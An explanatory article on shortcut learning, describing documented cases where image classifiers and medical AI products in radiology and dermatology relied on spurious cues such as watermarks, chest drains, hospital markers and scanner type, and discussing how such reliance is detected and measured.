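# How often deployed AI systems are later found to rely on spurious cues

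## What is a spurious cue, and when does a system count as deployed?

Image-reading AI systems sort pictures into categories, such as chest X-rays with or without pneumonia, harmless or cancerous moles, and intact or destroyed roofs. The system, or model, learns its sorting rules from example pictures labeled with the right answers. A training procedure adjusts it until its answers match those labels. A spurious cue is a feature that happens to accompany the right answer in the training data but is not evidence for it, such as ink on the skin beside a mole or the make of a hospital's scanner. When a model relies on a spurious cue, the decision rule it has learned is called a shortcut.

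One example comes from PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs that researchers used to compare programs that recognise twenty kinds of object. About a fifth of its horse pictures carry a copyright watermark at the bottom or bottom left. *Analyzing Classifiers* (2015) reported that a Fisher vector classifier (an older design that summarises small patches of the image and passes the summary to a simple statistical sorter) drew much of its evidence for "horse" from that corner. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues tested this by editing pictures. The classifier no longer recognised a horse after they removed the watermark from a horse photograph, and it labelled a picture of a sports car in a meadow "horse" after they pasted the watermark onto it.

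This did not show in the classifier's test score. Its average precision on horses, which measures how well it ranks horse pictures above the rest, was 80.45%. A deep neural network (a model built from many layers of simple units) scored 81.60% and based its answers on the horse and rider. By then, the watermark had been in the collection for about eight years. It cannot account for the whole 80%, since most of the horse pictures lack it. Lapuschkin and colleagues found that in many of those pictures, the classifier responded to hurdles and other features of show jumping.

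Researchers call reliance on a spurious cue a Clever Hans effect, after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof at exhibitions in Germany in the early 1900s. In 1904 a commission of thirteen correctly concluded that no tricks were involved. In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst traced the answers to the questioners, who bent forward slightly to watch the hoof and jerked their heads up when the count reached the right number. Hans tapped while they were bent forward and stopped when their heads jerked up. When Pfungst told him to tap 13 but stayed bent forward until the count reached 20, Hans tapped 20. The horse got 50 of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner and 2 of 35 when he could not.

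### Why training produces shortcuts and an ordinary test misses them

Training usually means making the average error on the example pictures as small as possible. Write $x$ for a picture, $y$ for its right answer, $f_\theta$ for a model with adjustable numbers $\theta$, and $L$ for the penalty on a wrong answer. The procedure then looks for

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \text{training data}}\,[L(f_\theta(x), y)].$$

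No term in the formula depends on how the model reaches its answer. As Pathak, Gupta and Jain (2026) explain in *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*, a model can therefore reach a low average penalty using only some part $z$ of the picture, if $z$ predicts $y$ about as well as the whole picture does on the training data.

Why shortcuts are common is less settled than why they are possible. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) points to the usual loss function, which does little to drive further learning once a simple predictor works, and to the usual optimisation methods, which favour simple functions. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) also cites noise. A watermark varies less from picture to picture than a horse does, so it can be the more consistent signal in the training set. Very large models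 may also memorise the few training pictures that lack the cue, so those exceptions no longer push the model to learn other features.

A model's design also matters. Lapuschkin and colleagues note that the Fisher vector classifier described each region of the picture separately, so a mark that always sat in one corner had its own block of numbers. The neural network had previously trained on ImageNet, a much larger and more varied collection with several horse-like animals in it. But it also used a shortcut, identifying some aeroplanes by the plain blue strips that the software had added at the edges to make the pictures square. In *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification*, Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2020) found that watermarks also misled detectors that flag anything unusual rather than sort pictures into named classes.

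An ordinary test does not catch spurious cues, because the test pictures come from the same source as the training pictures. Developers typically collect one pool of pictures, set aside a random part for testing and train on the rest. Geirhos and colleagues illustrate the problem with a toy task, telling stars from moons. In their training pictures, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A network could solve this task with at least three rules: go by shape, count white pixels (the moons are smaller), or go by position. All three rules score well on test pictures from the same source, so developers cannot tell from the score which one a network has learned. Their network had learned position, and it did no better than guessing on pictures that broke the link between position and shape.

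A random split puts the cue in both the training and test sets. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) describes the same problem in model selection, where the images developers use to choose between candidate models often contain the cue too. The usual remedy is an external test, which uses data from a place or source that supplied no training data.

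### A worked example

Suppose a hospital supplies X-rays for training, and an irrelevant mark appears on 80% of the images from diseased patients and 10% of those from healthy ones. A model learns to answer "diseased" whenever the mark is present and "healthy" otherwise.

Among 100 diseased and 100 healthy patients from that hospital, the model flags 80 of the diseased, so its sensitivity, the share of diseased cases flagged, is 80%. It leaves 90 of the healthy unflagged, so its specificity is 90%. Overall, it gets 170 of 200 right, or 85%. At a second hospital, staff put the mark on 20% of images regardless of the patient's condition. There the model flags 20 of 100 diseased patients and leaves 80 of 100 healthy ones unflagged, so its accuracy is 50%, the same as tossing a coin.

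| | Hospital that supplied the training data | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Mark present, diseased / healthy | 80% / 10% | 20% / 20% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 20% |
| Specificity | 90% | 80% |
| Accuracy, equal numbers of each | 85% | 50% |
| AUC | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The last row gives AUC, the measure that most medical papers report. AUC is the chance that a model scores a random diseased case above a random healthy one, with a tie counting as half. A model that guesses gets 0.5, and a perfect one gets 1.0. At the first hospital, the diseased image has the mark and the healthy one lacks it in 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of random pairs. Another 26% of pairs are ties, which add half their share, so the AUC is 0.72 + 0.13 = 0.85.

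Plain accuracy can mislead when disease is rare. If 100 of 1,000 patients at the second hospital are ill, the model flags 20 of them and correctly clears 720 of the 900 healthy patients. It is right 74% of the time, but its answers carry no information about who is ill because it flags 20% of both groups.

### When context is evidence

The mark in the example is spurious by construction. Real cases take more judgment, because surroundings often carry information. *Navigating Shortcuts* defines a correlation as spurious if it links the answer to a feature that isn't relevant to solving the given task in the intended way. Its running example is a program that separates waterbirds from landbirds. Waterbirds appear more often against water, but a duck on a lawn is still a waterbird, so the background is spurious when the task is to identify the kind of bird. If the task is to identify where the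 bird lives, the background is relevant and the bird's own features are spurious. The surroundings may also be part of the correct answer when a program maps flood damage.

Some spurious cues, like the water behind the duck, reflect a regularity in the world. Others, like the horse watermark, exist only because of how someone collected the pictures. The second kind is easier to condemn because it has no value outside that dataset.

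The lack of a causal link does not by itself make a cue spurious either. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, note that moonlight does not cause tides, but the phase of the moon affects both, so a program might predict tides reasonably well from the brightness of the night. Medicine has similar cases. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, point out that breast cancer is more common in women and melanoma in people with lighter skin, and that a model without information about sex or skin tone may diagnose less well. But relying too heavily on that information can harm men with breast cancer and dark-skinned patients with melanoma.

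A workable test for a spurious cue is whether the feature would still be evidence about the user's question in the cases where the system will be used. Strength of correlation is a poor substitute for this test. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024) defines a spurious attribute as one that is non-predictive of the class label, but *Navigating Shortcuts* objects that a spurious cue can match the label perfectly in a given dataset. The objection seems right, because if every horse picture had carried the watermark, it would have predicted the label very well without being any better evidence of a horse in new pictures.

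Researchers define spurious cues in different ways. Bell and Wang sorted 287 machine-learning papers by the problem each identified with spurious correlations, and a paper could fall into more than one category. In 44% of the papers, the problem was that the correlation fails to hold on new data; in 36%, that it is irrelevant to the task; in 28%, that it does harm; and in 18%, that a human would not use it. Only 4% relied on the statistical definition, a correlation without causation. Surveys of the same models could therefore report different counts if they use different definitions.

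### Reliance, lost accuracy and unequal accuracy

A model relies on a cue if changing the cue, while leaving the rest of the picture alone, changes the model's answers. Two other findings differ from reliance, though they are often taken as evidence of it.

A drop in accuracy at a new site is a reason to look for a spurious cue, but it doesn't prove there is one. Accuracy can also fall because the new site has a blurrier scanner or sees patients at an earlier stage of the disease. Passing an external test is only partial reassurance. If staff at a third hospital happen to use the mark exactly as the first hospital's staff do, the model will score 85% there too, even though it relies only on the mark.

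The other is unequal accuracy between groups of people. Brown and colleagues studied a skin-disease model that was much less sensitive to acne in older patients, with performance differing by up to 53% per decade of age. Their tests did not show that an age shortcut was the cause, even though acne patients in the data were on average 18.6 years younger than the others and the model encoded a good deal of information about age. They trained many versions of the model to encode more or less of this information, and the versions with more showed no significant tendency to be more unequal. Encoding age information also does not prove that a model uses it. Among their chest X-ray models that encoded similar amounts, those trained on age-balanced data differed in performance by an average of 1.6% per decade of age, and those trained on skewed data by 47%.

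The acne result also shows that a small difference can decide whether a model is judged to use a shortcut. The correlation between age information and inequality had a strength of 0.18, with a probability of about 7% that chance alone would produce one as strong. In a chest X-ray model for fluid around the lungs, the strength was 0.22 and the probability under 2%, and Brown and colleagues concluded that a shortcut was present. The two strengths are close, but only the second result meets a conventional 5% cut-off. Under the method's definition, an effect of age counts as a shortcut if it makes the model less fair without improving it "considerably", and the user decides what is considerable.

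Reliance is a matter of degree, so any count of models that rely on spurious cues needs a threshold. In the example of the invented hospitals, suppose a model follows the mark in a random half of its cases and judges the rest by real signs of disease, with 80% accuracy at any hospital. It scores 82.5% at the first hospital and 65% at the second. If it follows the mark in only a tenth of cases, the scores are 80.5% and 77%. Both models use the shortcut, but few people would withdraw the second one because of it.

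Kheiri, Rahnamayan and Makrehchi (2026), in *Deceptive bias measurement in deep learning*, propose a scale for how heavily models that read tissue slides from many medical centres rely on spurious cues. They train a model with no slides from one centre, then train it again with that centre's slides of every cancer type except one. Suppose errors on the missing type rise from 20% to 50%, while errors on the centre's other types fall from 20% to 10%. The model has evidently learned from the added slides to associate the centre's look with the wrong cancers. The score is the first change minus the second, or 0.3 − (−0.1) = 0.4. The scale runs from −2 to +2, and values near zero indicate little reliance, but someone still has to decide whether a score such as 0.4 is high enough to count as reliance on a spurious cue.

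### Three levels of deployment

The horse classifier was a research model, meaning that it appeared in papers but nobody sold it or used it for real decisions. A marketed product is a system that a regulator has authorised, or that a company sells or offers to the public, whether or not anyone has documented its routine use. A system is in routine use when documents show that its output feeds real decisions, such as which patient a doctor sees first or which district receives aid. A system in routine use may not be a marketed product, since a hospital can build one and use it daily without selling it. A company may also sell a product that customers leave switched off.

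The frequency differs by level, partly because the totals differ and partly because outsiders have more access to some systems than to others. Anyone with the skill can often rerun a research model on its public dataset, edit the images and publish the results. The maker of a commercial product usually keeps the model and its training data private, so an outside researcher may only be able to submit images and record the answers. One would therefore expect more research models than products on the list of systems known to use shortcuts, even if both were equally prone to them.

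Deployed systems and research models may well not be equally prone to relying on spurious cues. A company may have trained on pictures from dozens of hospitals and run external tests before launch, which should lower the rate. Or it may have tested only on pictures from its existing customers. The quantity of interest is the base rate, the share of all deployed systems that rely on a spurious cue, whether or not anyone has noticed. A rate measured on research models is not a reliable substitute for it.

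We must also choose what to count. A product used in five hundred hospitals and one that a single clinic tried for a month each count as one system, though a shortcut in the first would affect far more patients. Datasets cause a similar difficulty, because hundreds of models can be trained on one public dataset. The neural network in the horse study was also trained on PASCAL VOC photographs, but its answers barely changed when the watermark was removed. So we can't infer from a known cue in a shared dataset how many of the models trained on it rely on that cue.

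## Which spurious cues have been found in radiology systems?

ChestX-ray14 is a shared radiology dataset of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients of the Clinical Center of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Software extracted its labels, which cover fourteen diseases, from the radiologists' written reports. In 2017 Rajpurkar and colleagues trained a neural network called CheXNet on these images. Other groups have since rebuilt and tested CheXNet many times, partly because a version of it is public. All the chest X-ray shortcuts described below involve CheXNet, its dataset or both.

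### The hospital as a cue for pneumonia

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, rebuilt CheXNet to test whether a pneumonia model trained in one hospital system works in another. They used the NIH images, 42,396 X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and, for the external test only, 3,807 from Indiana University's patient network. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, but only 1.2% of those from NIH and 1.0% of those from Indiana.

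The hospital an image came from strongly predicts whether it shows pneumonia. In the two larger collections, about 91% of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the other images came from NIH. Suppose a rule ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image. If each pneumonia image is paired at random with an image without pneumonia, the rule puts 0.91 × 0.80 = 73% of the pairs in the right order. About 25% more are ties, which count as half, so the AUC is about 0.86. Zech and colleagues tried this rule on their test images and got 0.861.

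Their actual model, trained on images from both hospitals, reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two places, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. The combined score was higher because it also included pairs of images from different hospitals, where recognising the hospital helps. On images from Indiana, the AUC was 0.815. The gap was wider at a threshold low enough to catch at least 95% of pneumonia cases, where the model correctly cleared 71% of the images without pneumonia from the two familiar hospitals but only 23% of those from Indiana.

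Mount Sinai's patients were older, and many were too ill to leave the ward for their X-ray, so their lungs may have looked worse, which could also explain these figures. To isolate the effect of the hospital, the researchers assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Each set had an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and only the split of cases between the hospitals varied.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC at the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
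|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis in the training set, the better the model scored on images from the training hospitals and the worse it scored on images from Indiana. Only the model trained on the balanced set scored about the same on both. The Indiana scores in the right-hand column are imprecise because Indiana had just 39 pneumonia images. For example, the 95% interval around 0.641 runs from 0.55 to 0.73. But the gap between the two scores was statistically significant for all four unbalanced sets, which makes this experiment much better evidence of a shortcut than the original drop from 0.931 to 0.815.

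The researchers trained a separate network to identify which hospital an image came from, and it was right on 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. The corners were especially informative, because technicians place a metal marker there to show left from right. Covering the markers would probably not have made the source much harder to identify, because when the researchers divided each image into 49 regions, the network attributed an average of 36 of them to NIH with at least 95% certainty.

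A hospital that trains a model only on its own patients can have the same problem. At Mount Sinai, a network separated portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with no errors in 6,254 images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they went through the images by hand.

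The shortcut seems to have inflated the model's score more than it harmed its actual performance. The model trained on both hospitals still scored higher in Indiana (0.815) than the models trained on NIH alone (0.725) or Mount Sinai alone (0.756), though with 39 cases these differences could be due to chance. The danger would have been in trusting the inflated score of 0.931. All of these were research models.

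### Chest drains as a cue for pneumothorax

A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it by inserting a tube, called a chest drain, to let the air out. Many X-rays labelled "pneumothorax" therefore show patients who have already been diagnosed and treated. A model that has learned to detect drains will do well on those images but may miss undiagnosed patients, who need it most.

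Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found this pattern in ChestX-ray14. Their network reached an AUC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without, according to *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026). The dataset had no labels for drains, so a developer who computed only an overall score could not have seen the difference.

In *Impact of Confounding Thoracic Tubes and Pleural Dehiscence Extent* (2020), Rueckel, Trappmann and colleagues at the university hospital in Munich assembled a test set of 6,434 X-rays of patients lying on their backs, recording the size of each pneumothorax and whether a drain was present. They ran CheXNet and one other model, both trained on public data. For pneumothorax on one side of the chest, the overall AUCs were 0.765 and 0.704. But the models could not distinguish undrained patients who had a pneumothorax from drained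 patients who did not.

Rudolph, Schachtner and colleagues (2022), in *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation*, give more detailed CheXNet figures for these patients. Drains were present in 73.3% of the patients with a one-sided pneumothorax and 13.1% of those without one. When undrained patients with a pneumothorax were compared with drained patients without one, the AUC was between 0.483 and 0.593, depending on the size of the pneumothorax. When drained patients with a pneumothorax were compared with undrained patients without one, it was between 0.801 and 0.875. The claim that discrimination vanished is slightly too strong for pneumothoraces under 1 cm, where the 95% interval in the first comparison (0.542 to 0.644) stays above 0.5.

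CheXNet's AUC of about 0.5 in this comparison suggests that the drain and the real signs of disease roughly cancelled out, not that the model was guessing. A model that looked only for drains would have scored close to 0, because it would have ranked every drained patient without a pneumothorax above every undrained patient with one. Another of the Munich tests fits this reading. Rudolph and colleagues ran CheXNet on 563 emergency X-rays that showed no drains or other foreign material, and it scored 0.719. That is better than chance, but on the same images trainee radiologists scored 0.964 and trainee doctors from other specialties 0.837. CheXNet had learned something about pneumothorax, but much less than its published AUC of 0.889 implied.

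#### Outlining the disease

The Munich group also worked on a remedy with the medical scanner manufacturer Siemens Healthineers. Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021), in *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*, tested three successive prototypes. For the final one, annotators outlined the trapped air on every pneumothorax image in the training set. The model then had to learn where the pneumothorax was as well as whether there was one, and a drain is a poor guide to the exact shape of the trapped air.

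On 3,062 X-rays, the final prototype reached an AUC of 0.877. The models trained without outlines got no higher than 0.778, even though one of them, CheXNet, had trained on 112,120 images and the prototype on only 75,067. The prototype's score also depended less on whether the patients with a pneumothorax had drains. It scored 0.892 when they did and 0.831 when they did not, while an intermediate prototype, with outlines for 47% of its pneumothorax images, scored 0.767 and 0.601. Rueckel and colleagues describe the bias as reduced but not eliminated, and it remained clearest for pneumothoraces under 1 cm. Many of those were too small for anyone to outline, so the training set had few of them.

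It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the outlines. The final prototype also drew 58% of its training images from a range of clinics, including a small share from the hospital that supplied the test, and it did not use the pneumothorax labels that software had extracted from reports. The intermediate prototype had outlines for nearly half of its cases and still did worse overall than CheXNet. Rueckel and colleagues suggest that outlining could also protect against cues that nobody has identified, since the annotator marks the disease and does not need to know what else is in the image. That would be a large advantage over methods that start from a list of suspected cues, but drains were the only cue they measured.

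These were a manufacturer's internal prototypes, which the hospital tested on separate research computers before any sale. The drain case therefore involved systems closer to being sold than those in the pneumonia case. It also shows that at least one manufacturer knew about this cue and looked for it during development.

#### The drain problem in a newer model

MedCLIP, a newer type of research model, learns from X-rays and medical text together. In August 2026, Pedersen and colleagues froze its image encoder and trained simple classifiers on the output of successive layers, using ChestX-ray14. The final classifier's AUC for pneumothorax was 0.840 on images with drains and 0.812 on images without. This 0.028 gap is far smaller than the 0.170 gap that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found.

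The study divided both healthy and ill patients by whether they had a drain. If each AUC compares ill and healthy patients within one of those groups, as this division suggests, everyone in the comparison has the same drain status and the drain cannot affect the ranking. A model that detected only drains would score about 0.5 in both groups, with no gap between them. The study therefore does not show that the drain problem has almost gone. Only a comparison across the groups, like the one in Munich, can show whether a model is detecting the drain or the disease.

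The drain labels are also unreliable. The labels for healthy patients came from another neural network, which marked a drain in 46% of the healthy test images, compared with 13% of the healthy patients in Munich. Pedersen and colleagues checked five images themselves and found drains in three that were labelled drain-free.

The study's own case for a shortcut is based on how the classifiers' confidence changes from layer to layer. Earlier work had found that small, localised artificial cues, such as a red square, make a network's confidence rise in its later layers. MedCLIP's confidence on pneumothorax images also rose in the later layers, but it did so for both drained and undrained patients, as one would also expect from a network that had learned the real signs of disease.

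A less prominent result in the study is more suggestive of a spurious cue. On PadChest, a Spanish collection of chest X-rays, the AUC for pneumothorax was 0.875 overall but 0.801 on images from Philips scanners and 0.852 on those from the other manufacturer. Zech and colleagues also found a pooled score higher than the score for either part when they combined images from different hospitals. In the PadChest test set, 78 of the 82 pneumothorax images came from Philips scanners, so recognising the scanner would have helped the model predict pneumothorax. With just four pneumothorax images from the other manufacturer, this is only weak evidence that the model did so.

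### Markers, borders and data source in COVID-19 models

Chest drains look much the same in every hospital, so a model that relied on them could pass an external test. Zech and colleagues warned that models using such cues might generalise well and still be of little clinical use. Research on COVID-19 shows in more detail how an external test can expose some cues and miss others.

Early in the pandemic, several groups trained COVID-19 detectors on X-rays of infected patients from one source and X-rays of everyone else from another. Any consistent difference between the two sources then matches the diagnosis perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained their own models the same way. Their 408 positive images came from an online collection of figures from scientific papers and websites, and their negative images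 came from ChestX-ray14. The models lost half of their predictive performance when tested on X-rays from Spanish hospitals.

DeGrave and colleagues had expected models to generalize better when the positive and negative training images came from one region of Spain and one research team. But models trained on those images also did well on test images from the same source and badly on images from elsewhere. Simpler models did not close the gap, so network size did not explain it. The gap also remained when the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it, so less visible disease among the Spanish patients could not explain it either.

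To see which features the models used, the researchers made saliency maps, which mark the pixels with the most influence on a model's output. The maps highlighted the lungs in some images, but often also the left and right markers, arrows drawn on the X-ray, the edges of the picture, and the outline of the heart. The researchers then trained another kind of network to redraw negative X-rays as positive ones and the reverse. This network changed the haziness of the lungs, which is a real sign of the disease, but it also added and removed markers and altered the brightness of the borders.

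Neither method proves that a marker changes a diagnosis, so DeGrave and colleagues edited some images directly. They swapped the markers between X-rays of a patient with COVID-19 and a patient without it. The model's odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the uninfected patient and fell by a factor of about 280 for the infected one. These figures are so large partly because a neural network's outputs can be extreme, so it is more informative to compare them with the effect of swapping random patches of the same size. Out of 1,000 such patches, none lowered the infected patient's odds as much as the marker did, and about four raised the uninfected patient's odds as much. Moving an uninfected patient's shoulders to the top of the frame, where they tended to appear in the COVID-19 images, raised the odds about 700-fold.

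The style of the markers stopped working as a cue at the new hospitals, but other features can still work there. DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam through the chest, and both kinds of network also worked well on images from new hospitals. If men test positive more often than women at both the original and new hospitals, a model that uses sex as a cue will keep some of its accuracy in the external test.

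The researchers conclude that only a minority of their models' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. This conclusion goes a little beyond what they measured. They directly observed the loss of half the performance. For the remaining half, they showed that some cues carry over between hospitals and that one of them, the patient's position, affects the models' answers, but they did not measure how much of the remaining accuracy depends on such cues. The study tested research models built to resemble published ones, not the published models themselves or any product.

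### Scanner and patient details in hip fracture models

In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) used 23,602 hip X-rays from Mount Sinai, 3% of which showed a fracture. They trained models to predict the fracture and nineteen other facts from the image. Five of these concerned the patient, such as age or a recent fall, and fourteen concerned the hospital's procedures, such as the scanner used or the urgency of the order. The models could predict all twenty to some degree. The AUC was 1.00 for the model of scanner, 0.79 for whether the order was a priority, and 0.78 for the fracture itself.

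Badgeley and colleagues then changed the test set to find out what the 0.78 depended on. They paired each of 207 fracture images with the fracture-free image whose recorded facts were most similar, and repeated the matching with longer and longer lists of facts.

| Facts on which the two groups matched | AUC for fracture |
|---|---|
| None (random choice) | 0.77 |
| Age and sex | 0.76 |
| All patient facts | 0.67 |
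| All patient facts and hospital procedures | 0.52 |

When everything was matched, the model did no better than chance. A developer who ran a reasonable bias check by matching only for age and sex would have found nothing wrong.

Some of the lost accuracy came from real evidence of a hip fracture, such as old age or a recent fall, rather than from spurious cues such as the make of the scanner. But a radiologist usually knows the patient's age and history already. If the model's score also reflects them and the radiologist doesn't know this, the radiologist will count the same evidence twice. Badgeley and colleagues simulated this by combining the image score with the patient facts as if they were independent. This gave an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model that allowed for the overlap, so double counting lowered the AUC only slightly in this case.

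The model's design made shortcuts likely. It was trained on only 572 fracture images. The researchers shrank each X-ray to 299 × 299 pixels and then reduced it to ten numbers, which could easily erase a thin fracture line. The scanner was the best predictor of eight of those ten numbers. The researchers accepted these simplifications because they wanted to compare many models rather than build the best one.

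They also repeated the matching on a stronger hip fracture model by Gale and colleagues at the University of Adelaide. It had an AUC of 0.99 on both a random test set and a matched one. It was trained on about twice as many images, and a larger proportion of them showed fractures. A preliminary step cropped each image to the hip joint and kept it at high resolution, which removed the edges, where markers and text tend to be. The Adelaide data recorded fewer facts to match on, so the check was less demanding, but the high AUC makes a large hidden dependence on those facts unlikely. Both hip fracture models are research models, and like the two horse classifiers, they differ sharply in how much they rely on spurious cues.

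### Marketed products

None of these four radiology cases involves a marketed product, and marketed products may well be better protected against spurious cues. OsteoDetect, for example, is a fracture detector authorised by the US regulator. Badgeley and colleagues infer from the regulator's description that its developers trained it on images with the relevant pixels marked, much as in the Munich remedy.

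Among commercial products, the clearest evidence of reliance on something other than disease comes from breast screening. Mia, a system from the British company Kheiron Medical Technologies, carries the CE mark of compliance with European rules. Researchers ran it on 55,916 past screening examinations from north-east Scotland. At the threshold fixed in advance, Mia would have recalled 47.7% of the women for further tests, compared with the 5.0% that the screening service recalled.

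After Kheiron used local images to set a new threshold, the results showed that Mia's recall rate had jumped about threefold on four mammography machines when their software was upgraded, on a different date for each machine. Monthly recall rates were between 8.3% and 13.2% before the upgrade and between 23.8% and 38.6% after it. Mia itself had not changed, and the first human reader's recall rate hardly moved. With a separate threshold for each version of the machines' software, Mia recalled 13.0% of women overall and flagged 277 of 303 cancers, compared with 261 for the first reader.

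This comes close to a controlled experiment. The women came from the same population, the upgrades happened at different times, and human performance stayed steady, so the change in the images' appearance almost certainly caused the jump. Mia's answers therefore depended on a feature of the images that is not evidence of cancer. For Mia to have learned a shortcut, images like the upgraded ones would have to have been associated with cancer in its training data, and nothing indicates that they were. Mia may instead have given unreliable scores to images unlike those it was trained on.

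Sharma and Ng (2023), whose corresponding author works at Kheiron, were more optimistic about equipment, concluding that AI could act as one of the two readers across different screening programmes and types of mammography machine. The two findings are compatible because Mia ranked the women in Scotland very well, with an AUC of 0.95, and the problem was its threshold for recall.

A Swiss study found a larger problem with another product, iCAD's CE-marked ProFound AI, which gives each examination a score of up to 100. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran it on 22,673 past mammograms from three types of machine. After adjustment for age, breast density and other differences between the women, the average score was 6.4 on Philips machines, 15.8 on GE machines and 16.6 on Siemens machines. Among cancers that radiologists had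 found, the median score was 28 on the Philips machines and about 75 on the others.

A single threshold for Philips, Siemens and GE machines would have missed 12 of the 33 cancers that radiologists had found on Philips machines, but only 2 of 62 on Siemens and 2 of 20 on GE. A lower threshold for Philips would still have missed 8, so recalibration alone did not solve the problem. An iCAD executive told Blum and colleagues that the training images came mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines. This again suggests that the cause was unfamiliar images rather than a learned link between the machine and the diagnosis. The study simulated ProFound making decisions alone, but iCAD intends it to assist a radiologist, so the 12 missed cancers are not evidence that the system harmed 12 women.

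Google's mammography system needed a similar correction in a trial at 12 sites, where it processed 9,266 cases without influencing care. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) reports that the threshold had to be recalibrated because the images at these sites differed from earlier ones. The studies therefore found two marketed radiology products, Mia and ProFound, whose output shifted with the equipment. They did not demonstrate a learned shortcut in any marketed product or document one in any system in routine use.

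A large independent test of chest X-ray products measured their errors but not the causes of those errors. *Commercially Available Chest Radiograph AI Tools* (Plesner, Müller and colleagues, 2023) tested four products on the X-rays of 2,040 consecutive patients at four Danish hospitals. The trade publication Diagnostic Imaging identifies the products as Annalise Enterprise CXR, Milvue's SmartUrgencies, Oxipit's ChestEye and Siemens Healthineers' AI-Rad Companion. Their AUCs for pneumothorax ranged from 0.89 to 0.97, and their sensitivities from 63% to 90%.

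False alarms were the main weakness. When a product reported a pneumothorax, it was right 56% to 86% of the time, compared with 96% for the radiologists, according to *Radiologists Outperformed AI in Identifying Lung Diseases on Chest X-ray* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America. False alarms were most common on complicated images. For airspace disease, the cloudy patches that pneumonia and some other conditions produce, Plesner and colleagues found a specificity of 85% to 96% on images with at most one abnormality, but only 27% to 69% on images with four or more.

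Two of the errors can be explained without spurious cues. In one patient, all four products mistook a skin fold for a pneumothorax. A skin fold can look like the edge of a collapsed lung, so the products could make this error even if skin folds and pneumothorax were not associated in the training data. The products also mostly had lower specificity on X-rays taken from front to back, which hospitals often use for patients too ill to stand. DeGrave and colleagues had shown that networks easily recognise the direction of the beam, so the products may have used it as a sign of illness. But these patients also tend to have several abnormalities at once and poorer images, which would produce the same errors without any shortcut.

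A comparison like the one in Munich could show whether the four products rely on drains. But the Danish sample had only 78 patients with a pneumothorax, and splitting them by whether they had a drain and by the size of the pneumothorax would leave very small groups. A convincing test would need a collection closer in size to Munich's, which had 1,652 patients with a pneumothorax.

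## Which spurious cues have been found in dermatology systems?

Researchers have tested a marketed dermatology product by adding a suspected cue to pictures of skin and recording how the diagnoses changed. The chest X-ray products have not yet been tested this way. Dermatology's best-known case, which involves a research model and a ruler, is older and much less well documented.

### The ruler

Doctors often place a small ruler beside a skin lesion (any abnormal patch, from an ordinary mole to a cancer) before photographing it. *CAMEO* (2026), a paper on making skin-cancer models fairer across skin tones, explains that doctors measure the lesions that worry them. Rulers therefore appear more often in pictures of cancers.

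The ruler story comes from a group at Stanford University. Its paper *Dermatologist–level classification of skin cancer with deep neural networks* (Esteva, Kuprel and colleagues, 2017) presented a network that told malignant lesions from benign ones about as well as 21 dermatologists. The group had trained it on nearly 130,000 pictures from the internet and Stanford's own databases. Roberto Novoa, a dermatologist in the group, used the ruler as an example of bias in the data when interviewed for *The artificial brain as doctor* (Dermatology Times, apparently 2018). He said the network was "more likely to call it cancer" if a picture contained a ruler, because the pictures with rulers in their dataset more often showed malignant lesions. *Automated Classification of Skin Lesions* (Narla, Kuprel and colleagues, 2018), a reply to two letters about automated diagnosis, also mentions the ruler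 problem.

The network's performance was measured against that of dermatologists, but the effect of rulers was reported only as a remark by Novoa. Novoa did not say how many pictures had rulers, how far a ruler raised the network's score, or how accurate the network would have been without them. Because Novoa built the system, the remark is decent evidence that the effect existed, but it doesn't show how large the effect was.

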